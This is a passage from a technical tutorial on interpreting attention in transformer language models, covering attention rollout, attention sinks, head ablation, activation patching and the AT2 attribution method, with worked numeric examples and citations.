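### Multiplying attention by its gradient

To include the routes through later layers, researchers can multiply each weight by the gradient of the margin with respect to that weight:

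$$g_i = a_{Ti}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_{Ti}}$$

The product estimates how much the weight adds to the margin, compared with setting that weight to zero and leaving the others alone. If a head affected the margin only through the direct route, with the final scale fixed, the gradients in the example would be 0.01, −0.5 and 3, and the products would match the direct contributions. For heads in earlier layers, the gradient also accounts for what later layers do with the head's output. Lean Wang and colleagues used a score of this kind in 2023 to trace how information moves through label words.

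The calculation needs a backward pass through the model, which usually takes about twice as long as the forward pass and uses much more memory. But one backward pass covers every head and position, while testing each weight by intervention would take 39,168 runs.

Gradients fail when a later component has reached its maximum output. Suppose a later component adds $\min(1, 5a)$ to the margin, where $a$ is the weight on "positive". The component adds 1 for any weight above 0.2. At a weight of 0.60, the gradient is zero, so the score is zero, although setting the weight to zero would lower the margin by 1. Some researchers take the absolute value of the product, which hides whether a token raised or lowered the margin.

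### Following attention through several layers

None of these scores shows which words supplied the information at a position. Attention rollout tries to trace it back to the input by multiplying the attention patterns of successive layers. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced the method. In its common form, it averages each layer's patterns over heads to get $\bar{A}_\ell$ and then mixes in the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the information that the residual stream keeps in place:

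$$\hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}I \qquad\qquad R = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2\,\hat{A}_1$$

An example model has two layers and three positions, which hold the word "loved", the label "positive" and the final colon. In the first layer, the label gives 0.8 of its attention to "loved" and 0.2 to itself, and the colon attends only to itself. In the second layer, the colon gives 0.9 to the label, 0.1 to itself and nothing to "loved".

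After mixing in the identity matrix, the label's row in the first layer is 0.4 for "loved" and 0.6 for itself. The colon's row in the second layer is 0.45 for the label and 0.55 for itself. The colon's final scores are:

- "loved": 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18
- "positive": 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27
- final colon: 0.55 × 1 = 0.55

"Loved" gets a score of 0.18 even though the colon never attended to it, because its information could have travelled through the label.

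Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the most that could flow from a word to the answer position. In the example, "loved" gets 0.40, the smallest capacity along its route. Flow takes much more computation than rollout. For $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give a computational complexity of order $dn^2$ for rollout and $d^2n^4$ for flow, which comes to about 42,000 and 1.7 billion for 36 layers and the 34-token sentiment prompt.

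Rollout ignores value vectors, a weakness that the other corrections address. It treats 0.8 of the label's attention as 0.8 of the information, regardless of what the head passes on. It also leaves out the feed-forward layers, and its equal split between attention and the residual stream is a convention that may not match the model. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "influence" and "information flow" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for the exact changes in the model's internal vectors.

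The rollout map is also the same whether the researcher asks about "positive" or "negative". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes the same point about image classifiers. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to left-to-right models by appending the target answer to the prompt. On the question-answering dataset SQuAD, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for *AtMan*'s own method. The comparison is somewhat unfair to rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema designed for models that classify a whole text at once.

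### How attention sinks form

Raw weights and rollout are both misleading when a model has attention sinks. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary model for comparison. The first token received 46.7% of that model's attention on average across layers, and 83% in layer 21.

Sinks don't appear in every layer. In Llama-2-7B, attention in the first two layers goes mainly to recent tokens, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). The weight on the first token then jumps around layer 2. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that the length of the first token's internal vector jumps at the same layer.

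The usual explanation is that each row of weights has to add up to 1. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2023 suggestion by Xiao and colleagues that a head with no good match still has to put its weight somewhere. The first token is convenient because every later position can attend to it. Putting weight there also does little harm, since *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens.

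Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process in Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers transform it in the same way in every prompt.
2. This turns its vector towards a direction that an early feed-forward layer amplifies enormously, which gives a few entries of the vector extreme values. In Qwen3-8B, 99.93% of the tokens in the vocabulary had this effect when they came first.
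3. Later layers normalise the vector before they compute keys. The extreme entries swamp the rest, so the result is nearly the same whatever the token was.
4. The first token therefore has a nearly constant key, and many heads learn queries that match it by default.

Full stops and line breaks can become sinks in the same way, because some early heads attend mostly to the token itself at those positions. Prompts with demonstrations contain many of these tokens, so a high weight on a separator may reflect a sink rather than the model using the separator to find the examples.

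Attention sinks don't depend on the extreme values. When Sun and colleagues trained a model with additional normalisation, its largest internal values fell from 3,818 to 520, but its sink ratio, a measure of how common sinks are, barely changed (44.7% against 46.0%). *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) likewise concludes that different architectures produce sinks in different ways. Each component of the mechanism it identifies in GPT-2 is missing from at least one other model that still has sinks.

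### How sinks distort sums and maps

Because a sink makes every other span look unimportant, many researchers drop the first token and rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1. In the example at the start of this section, the labels then get 0.67 and 0.33. But a head with weights of 0.98 on the first token, 0.005 on "negative" and 0.015 on "positive" ends up with 0.25 and 0.75. It now seems to attend to the labels as strongly as the other head, although they received only 2% of its attention. Averaging such rescaled maps counts nearly inactive heads as much as active ones. It is safer to leave the weights as they are, report the sink's share separately and compare contributions.

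The effect on rollout is severe. Suppose each layer, averaged over heads, gives half its attention to the first token. After rollout mixes in the identity matrix, each layer moves a quarter of the score still on other tokens to the first token. That score stays there because the first token can attend only to itself. After 36 layers, the other tokens together have $0.75^{36}$ of the score, or about 0.003%.

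A sink can also look like a preference for a certain distance. If a researcher always measures attention from position 101, a sink on the first token appears as strong attention to tokens 100 positions back.

Leaving out the first token doesn't always remove the problem. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examined 11 families of models and found weaker sinks on other tokens, which arise mainly in the middle layers and sometimes last for only a few. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found sinks on language tags and punctuation in the translation model NLLB-200, and filtered them out by token identity before analysing the weights. Filtering out sinks this way is reasonable for mapping attention to words, but blocking the model's access to them would be a mistake. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* notes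 that removing sinks can severely damage models that generate text from left to right.

### What sinks do for a model

The example head shows why removing a sink can matter. If we block the first token, the softmax redistributes its weight to the labels, which then get 0.67 and 0.33. The head's effect on the margin rises from 0.207 to 0.667. The first token added only 0.007 directly, but because it received 70% of the weight, the labels had only 30% of the influence they would otherwise have had.

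A head can therefore use a sink to control the strength of its output. Sun and colleagues tested this by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, some of which had an explicit gate that could reduce each head's output. When the gate's setting depended on the current internal vector, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 6.4%, and the model predicted text equally well. When the setting was the same for every input, the ratio fell only to 41.3%. This is good evidence that sinks make up for a control that ordinary attention lacks, at least in models of this design.

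They also trained models only on predictions with long contexts, leaving the first 1,023 positions of each training text out of the loss. This reduced the sink ratio to 13.0%. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby text when distant text isn't useful.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that attention sinks prevent over-mixing, in which the vectors at different positions absorb too much information from one another. This fits with the idea that a head can use a sink to reduce its output, since a head that attends mostly to a token with a very short value vector barely changes the residual stream.

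Qiu and colleagues built the control into the architecture. Their gate multiplies the head's averaged values, entry by entry, by numbers between 0 and 1:

$$o'_t = W_O\left(g_t \odot \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}v_i\right), \qquad g_t = \sigma(W_g h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the normalised residual stream at the reading position, $W_g$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With the gate, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gated models also predicted held-out text slightly better than the ordinary ones.

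Attention maps from gated models are easier to read, but they still need correcting. A head with weights of 0.67 and 0.33 on the labels and a gate of 0.30 on every entry makes the same label contributions, −0.10 and +0.30, as the example head with its sink. Unlike the sink, the gate does not appear in the attention pattern, so the formula for direct contributions must use $g_T \odot v_i$ in place of $v_i$ for these models.

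Sink strength also varies with training. Sun and colleagues found that doubling the training text from 100 to 200 billion tokens raised the sink ratio from 46.0% to 63.3%, and that changing the learning rate moved it between 18.6% and 51.5%. A later checkpoint may therefore put less weight on the label tokens only because its sinks have grown.

### Comparing a head with its usual behaviour

A head may also attend to a word in much the same way in any text, in which case a high weight on "positive" is weak evidence of how the model uses the demonstrations. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) develops a baseline, called a mean field, for this routine attention.

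They ran each model on about two million tokens of ordinary text. For each head, they recorded $W_{st}$, the average attention that a reading token of type $s$ gives to each occurrence of type $t$, where a type is an entry in the vocabulary. They also recorded the average vector $\mu_t$ that the head passes on from type $t$. In a new prompt with $n_t$ occurrences of type $t$, the predicted attention to that type is

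$$\hat{A}_{st} = \frac{n_t W_{st}}{\sum_{t'} n_{t'} W_{st'}}$$

The predicted output is the sum of $\hat{A}_{st}\,\mu_t$ over the types in the prompt. If $A_{st}$ is the actual attention and $\bar{v}_t$ the average vector the head actually passes on from that type, the gap between the actual output $z$ and the prediction $\hat{z}$ has two parts:

$$z - \hat{z} = \underbrace{\sum_t (A_{st} - \hat{A}_{st})\,\bar{v}_t}_{\text{unusual attention}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \hat{A}_{st}\,(\bar{v}_t - \mu_t)}_{\text{unusual values}}$$

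The table applies this to the example head, with invented figures for its usual behaviour.

| Token | Usual weight | Actual weight | Usual effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| "negative" | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "positive" | 0.10 | 0.10 | +1 | +3 |

The baseline predicts an effect of 0.058 on the margin, but the actual effect is 0.207. Unusual attention accounts for −0.051 of the difference and unusual values for +0.20. "Positive" receives exactly its usual weight, but the information stored at its position, perhaps about the review before it, is unusual in this prompt. A map of the attention weights wouldn't show that.

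Adler and colleagues measured the gap by the angle between the actual and predicted outputs, with 0 meaning the same direction. In GPT-2, the average over heads was 0.37 for prompts with five demonstrations, such as "hot:cold", and 0.29 for ordinary text. In Gemma-2-2B the figures were 0.50 and 0.47. Unusual attention accounted for most of the gap in both models, but it isn't by itself a sign of in-context learning. In GPT-2, sequences of random tokens scored higher on unusual attention than ordinary text did, although they contained nothing to learn. Random tokens form combinations that the averages from ordinary text describe poorly.

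The baseline ignores word order and adds together repeated tokens, so if both demonstrations had the label "positive", it couldn't show which one the head attended to. It also depends on the text used for the averages, and Adler and colleagues estimated averages only for the 1,000 most common types, which may not include an unusual label. A head with a small deviation can still be important. Some previous-token heads in GPT-2 ranked near the bottom because they do the same thing everywhere, yet induction heads rely on them.

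The baseline gave mixed results for finding function vector heads. In Gemma-2-2B, only two or three of its top ten heads for a task were also among the ten with the largest causal effects. Adler and colleagues added the summed outputs of each set to prompts without demonstrations. The heads chosen by deviation led to correct answers on 96% of past-tense questions, compared with 47% for the heads chosen by causal effect. For capital cities, the figures were 1% and 91%.

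### A head that lowers the score of the token it attends to

Some heads attend to a word and make the model less likely to predict it. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes such a head in GPT-2 Small, head 7 in layer 10. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

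On the sentiment prompt, a head of this kind might put 0.67 of its attention on "positive" and change the margin by −1 per unit of attention, lowering it by 0.67. Its attention pattern would look like a label-copying head's. Value norms wouldn't distinguish the two heads, but direct logit attribution would, because it keeps the sign.

The suppressing head attends to "positive" because earlier layers already support that answer, and it then reduces that support. Its high attention weight is therefore partly a result of the prediction, although the attention pattern suggests the opposite order. Such a head can also mask the effect of removing a copying head. The removal leaves less support for "positive", so the suppressing head subtracts less and the margin falls by less than the copying head's own contribution.

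### Why a head attends where it does

Copy suppression raises the question of what in the query and key produced the match. Researchers at Anthropic published a method for answering it in 2025, which they call query-key (QK) attribution. They describe the vectors at the reading position and the position read as sums of features, which are directions that stand for recognisable properties. Because the attention score is a dot product of two linear transformations, it splits into one term for each pair of features:

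$$\frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}} = \sum_{m}\sum_{n} \frac{(W_Q x_m)\cdot(W_K y_n)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $x_m$ are the features at the position that attends, and $y_n$ are the features at the position it attends to. For example, a head might give "positive" a score of 2 and "negative" a score of 1. A feature at the answer position for "a label comes next" might match a feature for "this is a label" and add 1.2 to both scores. A feature for "the review is favourable" might add 0.8 to the score for "positive", the label of the favourable review, and subtract 0.2 from the score for "negative". The shared 1.2 explains why the head attends to labels at all, and the difference of 1.0 explains why it attends more to "positive".

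The explanation depends on features that reconstruct the model's vectors imperfectly, so part of the attention score remains unexplained. It also covers only the score, so it can't distinguish a head that copies a token from one that suppresses it.

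## Testing a reading by blocking attention and removing tokens

An attention score, even a corrected one, is in effect a prediction about what the model would do without a token. Researchers test this prediction by changing the input or the model's internal computation and measuring the logit margin again. The change can be as broad as deleting a word or as narrow as swapping one head's query at one position. A broad change captures influence through every path in the model but disturbs many things at once, while a narrow change isolates one step but misses influence through other paths.

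### Deleting or replacing a token

Deleting the label "positive" at position 23 of the sentiment prompt tests whether that token affects the prediction by any route. The deletion also shifts the eleven tokens after it one position earlier and leaves the second demonstration without an answer. If the margin falls, the cause could be the missing label or the broken format.

Replacing the label with another one-token word keeps the other tokens in their positions, but the result depends on the word. Suppose "positive" adds 1 to the margin and "negative" would subtract 1. Replacing "positive" with "negative" then lowers the margin by 2, twice what the original label contributed. An unrelated word such as "table" removes the support without adding any to the other answer. But a review labelled "table" is unlike most text the model saw in training, and that alone may change the margin. Trying several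 replacements shows how much the result depends on the choice.

A model may also infer a removed token from the remaining text. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how language models recover from corrupted inputs. In the sentiment prompt, "I loved every scene" makes a missing label easy to guess, so removing the label might barely change the margin even if the model normally reads it.

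### Blocking attention to a span

Attention blocking leaves the text alone and stops chosen positions from reading a span. The usual method sets the span's attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, as the causal mask does for later tokens. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) shows that this is the same as setting the span's weights to zero after the softmax and then rescaling the rest to add up to 1:

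$$\tilde a_{ti} = \frac{m_i\,a_{ti}}{\sum_j m_j\,a_{tj}}$$

Here $m_i$ is 0 for a blocked position and 1 otherwise. A researcher can also zero the weights without rescaling the rest, which removes the span's contribution and leaves the other contributions unchanged.

The two methods can give very different results. The table shows the results of applying both to the head from the previous section. That head puts 0.70 of its attention on the first token, 0.20 on "negative" and 0.10 on "positive", and normally adds 0.207 to the margin.

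| Blocked token | Head's effect after masking | Head's effect after zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| "positive" | −0.103 | −0.093 |
| "negative" | +0.384 | +0.307 |
| First token | +0.667 | +0.200 |

Masking and zeroing roughly agree for the labels but not for the first token, which is an attention sink. Masking that token more than triples the head's effect, while zeroing its weight hardly changes the effect. Masking tests what the head would do if the token were unavailable, and zeroing tests what the token itself contributed. Masking also increases the head's attention to every other token it reads, and zeroing leaves a row of weights that adds up to less than 1, which never happens in a normal run.

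The size of an intervention's immediate effect is a poor guide to its final effect. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compared masking the first token with zeroing its value in a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. Masking caused the larger change within the attention layer on average, but it changed the final action less in all 15 starting states. This is evidence against the explanation that the redistributed attention rebuilt what the first token had contributed, and it places the cause of masking's smaller final effect in later computation.

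The researcher must also choose which positions to block from attending to a label. Stopping only the answer position from attending to "positive" blocks 1,152 connections in Qwen3-8B, one per head. The label can still influence the answer indirectly, for example if the position of "superb" attends to the label and the answer position then attends to "superb". Stopping all eleven later positions from attending to the label blocks 12,672 connections and cuts the label off completely. If the narrow block lowers the margin by 0.8 and the complete one by 1.4, some of the label's influence probably passes through intermediate positions. The 0.6 difference is only a rough measure of that part, because effects in a transformer don't simply add up.

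Blocking attention to a span in a few layers at a time shows which layers use information from that span. Geva and colleagues used this method in 2023 to study how models recall facts. They blocked attention from the last position to either the subject of a sentence or the sentence's other words, over different ranges of layers. They found that the last position drew on the other words in earlier layers than it drew on the subject.

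### Ablating a head

Researchers can test a span by blocking it in every head. To test a single head, they remove its output, most simply by setting it to zero. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes an easy mistake in the code for this. In GPT-2 Small, each layer joins the outputs of 12 heads, with 64 entries each, into one vector and multiplies it by the output matrix, which mixes them. The researcher therefore has to zero the head's 64 entries before the multiplication. Zeroing 64 entries afterward removes part of every head's contribution.

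For most heads, setting the output to zero removes the head's average effect as well as the part that depends on the prompt. Suppose a head adds 1.2 to the margin when the right answer is "positive" and subtracts 0.4 when it is "negative". If the two cases are equally common, its average effect is +0.4, which later layers may have adapted to during training. Setting the output to zero on a "positive" prompt lowers the margin by 1.2. Mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output, lowers it by 0.8, the part that depends on the prompt.

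*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) recommends taking the average over reference prompts with the same structure, at the same positions. Its own experiments on reasoning models used zero ablation instead, because the versions of mean ablation that were practical there often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. Zero ablation is a blunter test that shows what happens when a group of heads stops working altogether.

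A variant replaces the head's output with its average from prompts that call for the opposite answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) runs this test alongside zero ablation because the results can disagree. If other heads carry the same information, zeroing one head's output may change nothing, but replacing it with the opposite-answer average can still shift the answer. Together, these results show that the head can influence the answer even though the model doesn't need it.

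Researchers can also change only a head's attention pattern. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* replaced the patterns of chosen heads with equal weights over all available positions. The head still passes on an average of the values but no longer selects among tokens. On the sentiment prompt, each label would get a weight of 1/34, and a fall in the margin would suggest that the head's selection mattered.

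Olsson and colleagues removed a head's output while holding every attention pattern fixed. Repeating the ablation with the patterns free to change gives the head's total effect, including its influence on where later heads attend.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal vector in one run with the corresponding vector from another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The researcher works in three steps:

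1. Run the first prompt, called the source, and save its internal vectors.
2. Run the second prompt, called the target, and record its answer.
3. Run the target again with one vector replaced by the saved one, and see whether the answer moves towards "Paris".

If it does, the replaced vector carried some of the difference between the prompts. If it doesn't, *PatchLens* infers that the relevant information was elsewhere. That inference is slightly too strong, since later components may have received the new information and overridden it.

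Researchers often report the result as a share of the gap between the two runs:

$$r = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{target}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{target}}}$$

Suppose the sentiment prompt has a margin of 1.4, and a version whose last review reads "The acting was awful" has a margin of −1.6. If a patch lowers the first prompt's margin to 0.4, it has moved the margin a third of the way to the second prompt's. The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. Even then, the patched run combines vectors that no single prompt would have produced together.

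Patching a head's query, keys and values separately shows which of them accounts for the difference. Suppose a head finds the demonstration whose sentiment matches the last review and copies its label. On the original prompt, 0.70 of its attention goes to "positive" and 0.20 to "negative". If the labels' values move the margin by +1 and −1 per unit of attention, the head adds 0.50 to the margin.

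| Source prompt | Head's effect there | Query patched | Keys patched | Values patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last review changed to "awful" | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Labels of the demonstrations swapped | −0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |

With the first source prompt, only the query matters. The labels come before the changed word, so the causal mask keeps their keys and values identical in both runs. With the second, the head attends to the same positions but the labels there are different, so only the values matter. The second row assumes that the head's keys represent the reviews. If they represented the label words, swapping the labels would change the keys too.

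Many current models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, so patching the shared keys would change all of those heads. TransformerLens gives each head its own copy, so each can be patched separately. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids the problem by patching each head's averaged values, just before the output matrix. This isolates one head but doesn't separate the effect of its attention pattern from that of its values.

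*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes between exploratory and confirmatory patching. In exploratory patching, the researcher sweeps over the model, patching one component at a time across layers and positions. In confirmatory patching, the researcher tests a finished explanation by patching many components together to check that the proposed set includes everything the task needs. Individual patches can identify a label-copying head without revealing that it depends on other heads.

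### Choosing controls

Almost any intervention does some damage, so a fall in the margin means little without a comparison. If blocking "positive" lowers the margin by 0.8, the researcher should also block an unrelated span of the same length, such as "every" or "scene". If that lowers the margin by 0.7, most of the first drop was probably a general effect of blocking a token. The control span should receive a similar amount of attention, since masking a heavily attended token redistributes more weight. The first token is a bad control for a label because it usually receives much more attention.

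The usual control for a set of heads is an equal number of random heads from the same layers. Yin and Steinhardt found most induction heads in the early-middle layers, so random heads drawn from the whole model would often come from layers with a different role. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) selected the top 2% of heads in each layer by copying score and compared them with the same number of random heads from that layer.

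Patching experiments need further controls. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* compares its patches with patches from a prompt that follows the same rule but uses entirely different tokens. If both restore the answer, the heads must carry something that doesn't depend on the particular tokens, such as the rule. The paper also patches random heads outside the proposed circuit at the same positions.

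Head ablations also need to be tested on prompts that weren't used to select the heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* did this in GPT-2 Small. Removing the selected heads hurt performance on a copying task more than on an arithmetic task. But this difference was only weakly distinguishable from the difference after removing random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker still in a larger rerun planned in advance (p = 0.274).

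The arithmetic comparison had its own weakness, because the model could barely do arithmetic, so its accuracy had little room to fall. On a very easy task, a model's confidence may fall a good deal before any answer changes. The logit margin will show this fall even when accuracy stays the same.

A striking result may also be specific to one model or dataset. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, zeroed the attention weights of one head at a time and measured how well the model's predictions matched human reading times. At one checkpoint of Pythia-70M, removing heads with high induction scores tended to improve the match, with a correlation of 0.70 on one set of reading data. They then tested five checkpoints of each of five models on four sets of reading data. More than half of the checkpoints showed no significant correlation, and for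 the GPT-2 models the correlation was generally negative. They concluded that the evidence did not support attributing the poorer match to specific heads.

### When other heads compensate

A head that contributes to an answer can seem unimportant when removed, because other parts of the model make up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text. It compared each head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with how far that logit fell when the head's output was replaced with its output on other text. If a head contributes 1.0 and the logit falls by only 0.6, the rest of the model has repaired 0.4. Each head was measured on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. For many heads in later layers, the model repaired some of the loss, but the amount varied from token to token.

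McDougall and colleagues examined two ways this happens in GPT-2 Small. Three heads help the model complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" by copying "Mary". When the researchers removed these heads, some suppressing heads attended less to the name and so subtracted less from its logit. Backup heads, which had attended little to the name while the copying heads were promoting it, now attended to it more and raised its logit.

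Backup heads are hard to find in an intact model because removing one by itself has little effect. Suppose head A adds 1.0 to the margin, and head B adds 0.8 only when A is missing.

| Heads removed | Change in the margin |
|---|---|
| A | −0.2 |
| B | 0 |
| A and B | −1.0 |

Testing the heads one at a time would lead us to dismiss B and underrate A. To find heads like B, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first removes the main heads, then measures the effect of removing each of the others. It also accounts for how much each head mattered in the intact model, since a backup is a head that becomes more important when the main heads are gone.

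Removing heads can also appear to improve in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the drop in loss from early to late tokens, and this score rose when they removed most heads other than induction heads. They suggest that some tokens are predictable both from general knowledge of language and from the earlier text. Damaging a head that supplies the general knowledge makes early predictions worse, while late predictions can still use the context. The score then rises even though the model is no better at using examples. Reporting the early and late losses alongside the score would make this visible.

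### Crosbie and Shutova's test of induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, combined head ablation with attention blocking in two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They scored every head for prefix matching on sequences of 50 random tokens repeated four times, averaging each head's score over five such sequences. They then removed the highest-scoring 1% or 3% of heads, about 10 or 31 in Llama and 23 or 69 in InternLM2.

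They removed each head by replacing its output with its average over 500 long samples of ordinary English. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random heads from the same layers. The samples contained no demonstrations, so the averages may have been a poor match for the test prompts, but any damage from the mismatch would affect the control heads too.

Some of the tasks used patterns that a model is unlikely to have learned in training. In one, the model had to label four letters "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. In another, a fruit followed by an animal was "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was "Bar". When the test item was "mango shark", the prompt never included a demonstration such as "mango monkey", so the model couldn't succeed by finding the same fruit in an earlier demonstration.

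With ten demonstrations, removing the 1% of Llama's heads with the highest induction scores lowered accuracy on the letter-repetition task from 91.3% to 59.7%. Guessing would score about 50%. Removing random heads lowered accuracy only to 85.9%. The next table gives the results for removing 3% of heads.

| Model and task, ten demonstrations | Intact | Induction heads removed | Induction pattern blocked | Random heads removed |
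|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, letter repetition | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2, letter repetition | 88.1 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, word pairs | 95.6 | 89.1 | 83.3 | 96.3 |

The results for the blocked pattern come from a narrower test, in which Crosbie and Shutova left the heads running but blocked their attention to the tokens an induction head should attend to, those that directly followed earlier tokens of the same kind as the current one. For the word pairs, a fruit could no longer attend to whatever had followed an earlier fruit, and a colon could no longer attend to the earlier labels. In most settings, this hurt Llama's performance nearly as much as removing the heads did. The heads' effect on these tasks therefore seems to depend largely on attention to those tokens.

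In InternLM2, blocking the pattern did more damage than removing the heads. With 3% of heads, the gap reached 11.3 percentage points on letter repetition. Crosbie and Shutova took this as a sign that the heads depend on their particular pattern. The masking itself may also explain part of the gap. It shifts a head's attention weight from the right tokens to others, so the head may actively promote wrong answers. Removing a head replaces its output with an average, which can't have that effect. Blocking an equal number of unrelated tokens in the same heads would help separate the two explanations.

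They also tested ordinary language tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether a sentence is subjective, and measured how much ten demonstrations improved performance compared with none. On the subjectivity task, removing the 1% of Llama's heads with the highest induction scores cut this benefit by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On the sentiment dataset SST-2, the benefit fell by 113%, so the model did worse with demonstrations than without them. The hate-speech dataset ETHOS was an exception in Llama, where removing induction heads did not do clearly more harm than removing random ones. In InternLM2, removing 3% of heads at random appeared to reduce the benefit on one task more than removing induction heads did, partly because the random removal had raised accuracy without demonstrations.

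These results are good evidence that the selected heads mattered in both models, but weaker evidence that they mattered because of induction. Crosbie and Shutova selected heads by their attention alone, so the set may have included heads that also scored highly for function vectors, as Yin and Steinhardt pointed out. The blocking experiment tests the role of the pattern more directly, but it covered only the artificial tasks. Crosbie and Shutova also acknowledge that removing one mechanism cannot rule out others.

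### Learning which heads predict the effect of removal

Testing a new prompt by intervention takes many runs of the model. Reading attention weights takes almost no extra computation, but averaging them over all heads gives unreliable results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues combine the two approaches in AT2 (Attribution with Attention). The method uses interventions on a set of training prompts to learn how much weight to give each head, then applies those weights to the attention in new prompts.

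AT2 gives every head $h$ one coefficient $\theta_h$, and scores a span $s$ by

$$\tau_s = \sum_h \theta_h\,S_h(s)$$

where $S_h(s)$ is the head's total attention to the span, averaged over the tokens of the answer if there are several. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 prompts with the model's answers. For each one, they made 32 random selections of spans, keeping each span with a probability of one half, and measured the probability of the original answer with the other spans blocked. They then adjusted the coefficients until the total score of the spans kept in each selection correlated as well as possible with the log-odds of the answer.

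The main text of their paper describes the blocking as an attention mask, while the appendix describes it as setting attention scores to zero. The difference would matter if "scores" meant the values before the softmax, because the exponential of zero is 1, so a token with a score of zero would still receive some attention.

Two measures show how well a method's scores match the effects of removing spans. The top-$k$ drop is the fall in the log-probability of the answer $Y$ after removing the $k$ highest-scoring spans from the prompt $X$:

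$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without the top } k)$$

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests the whole set of scores. For many random selections of spans $K_j$, it compares the actual probability $p_j$ of the answer with the sum of the scores of the spans that remain:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\{p_j\},\ \Big\{\sum_{s \in K_j}\tau_s\Big\}\Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both lists have the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

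Suppose a model has only two heads, and we want to score three words of the sentiment prompt. AT2 has learned a coefficient of 2 for the first head and 0 for the second.

| Word | Head 1 | Head 2 | Plain average | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "loved" | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| "positive" | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| "negative" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The plain average ranks "loved" first, and AT2 ranks "positive" first. We now block different words and record the probability of the answer "positive".

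| Words kept | Probability of the answer | Sum of averages | Sum of AT2 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| "positive", "negative" | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.40 |
| "positive" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| "loved", "negative" | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Removing AT2's top word lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.20, a top-1 drop of log 3, or 1.10. Removing the average's top word lowers it only to 0.50, a drop of 0.18. The AT2 sums rank the four cases in the same order as the probabilities, so AT2's LDS is 1. The sums of the averages rank the last case second, which gives an LDS of 0.4.

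### Accuracy and cost of AT2

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries and answers based on documents, and on the final answers of a reasoning model, where the spans included parts of its own earlier reasoning. They measured the top-5 drop and LDS on 400 prompts from each dataset. AT2 did better than plain averaging and gradients. It did about as well as fitting separate scores to each answer from many ablations, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did poorly. Coefficients from general-purpose prompts worked about as well as those from the task at hand.

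| Method | Cost for each new answer | One-off cost |
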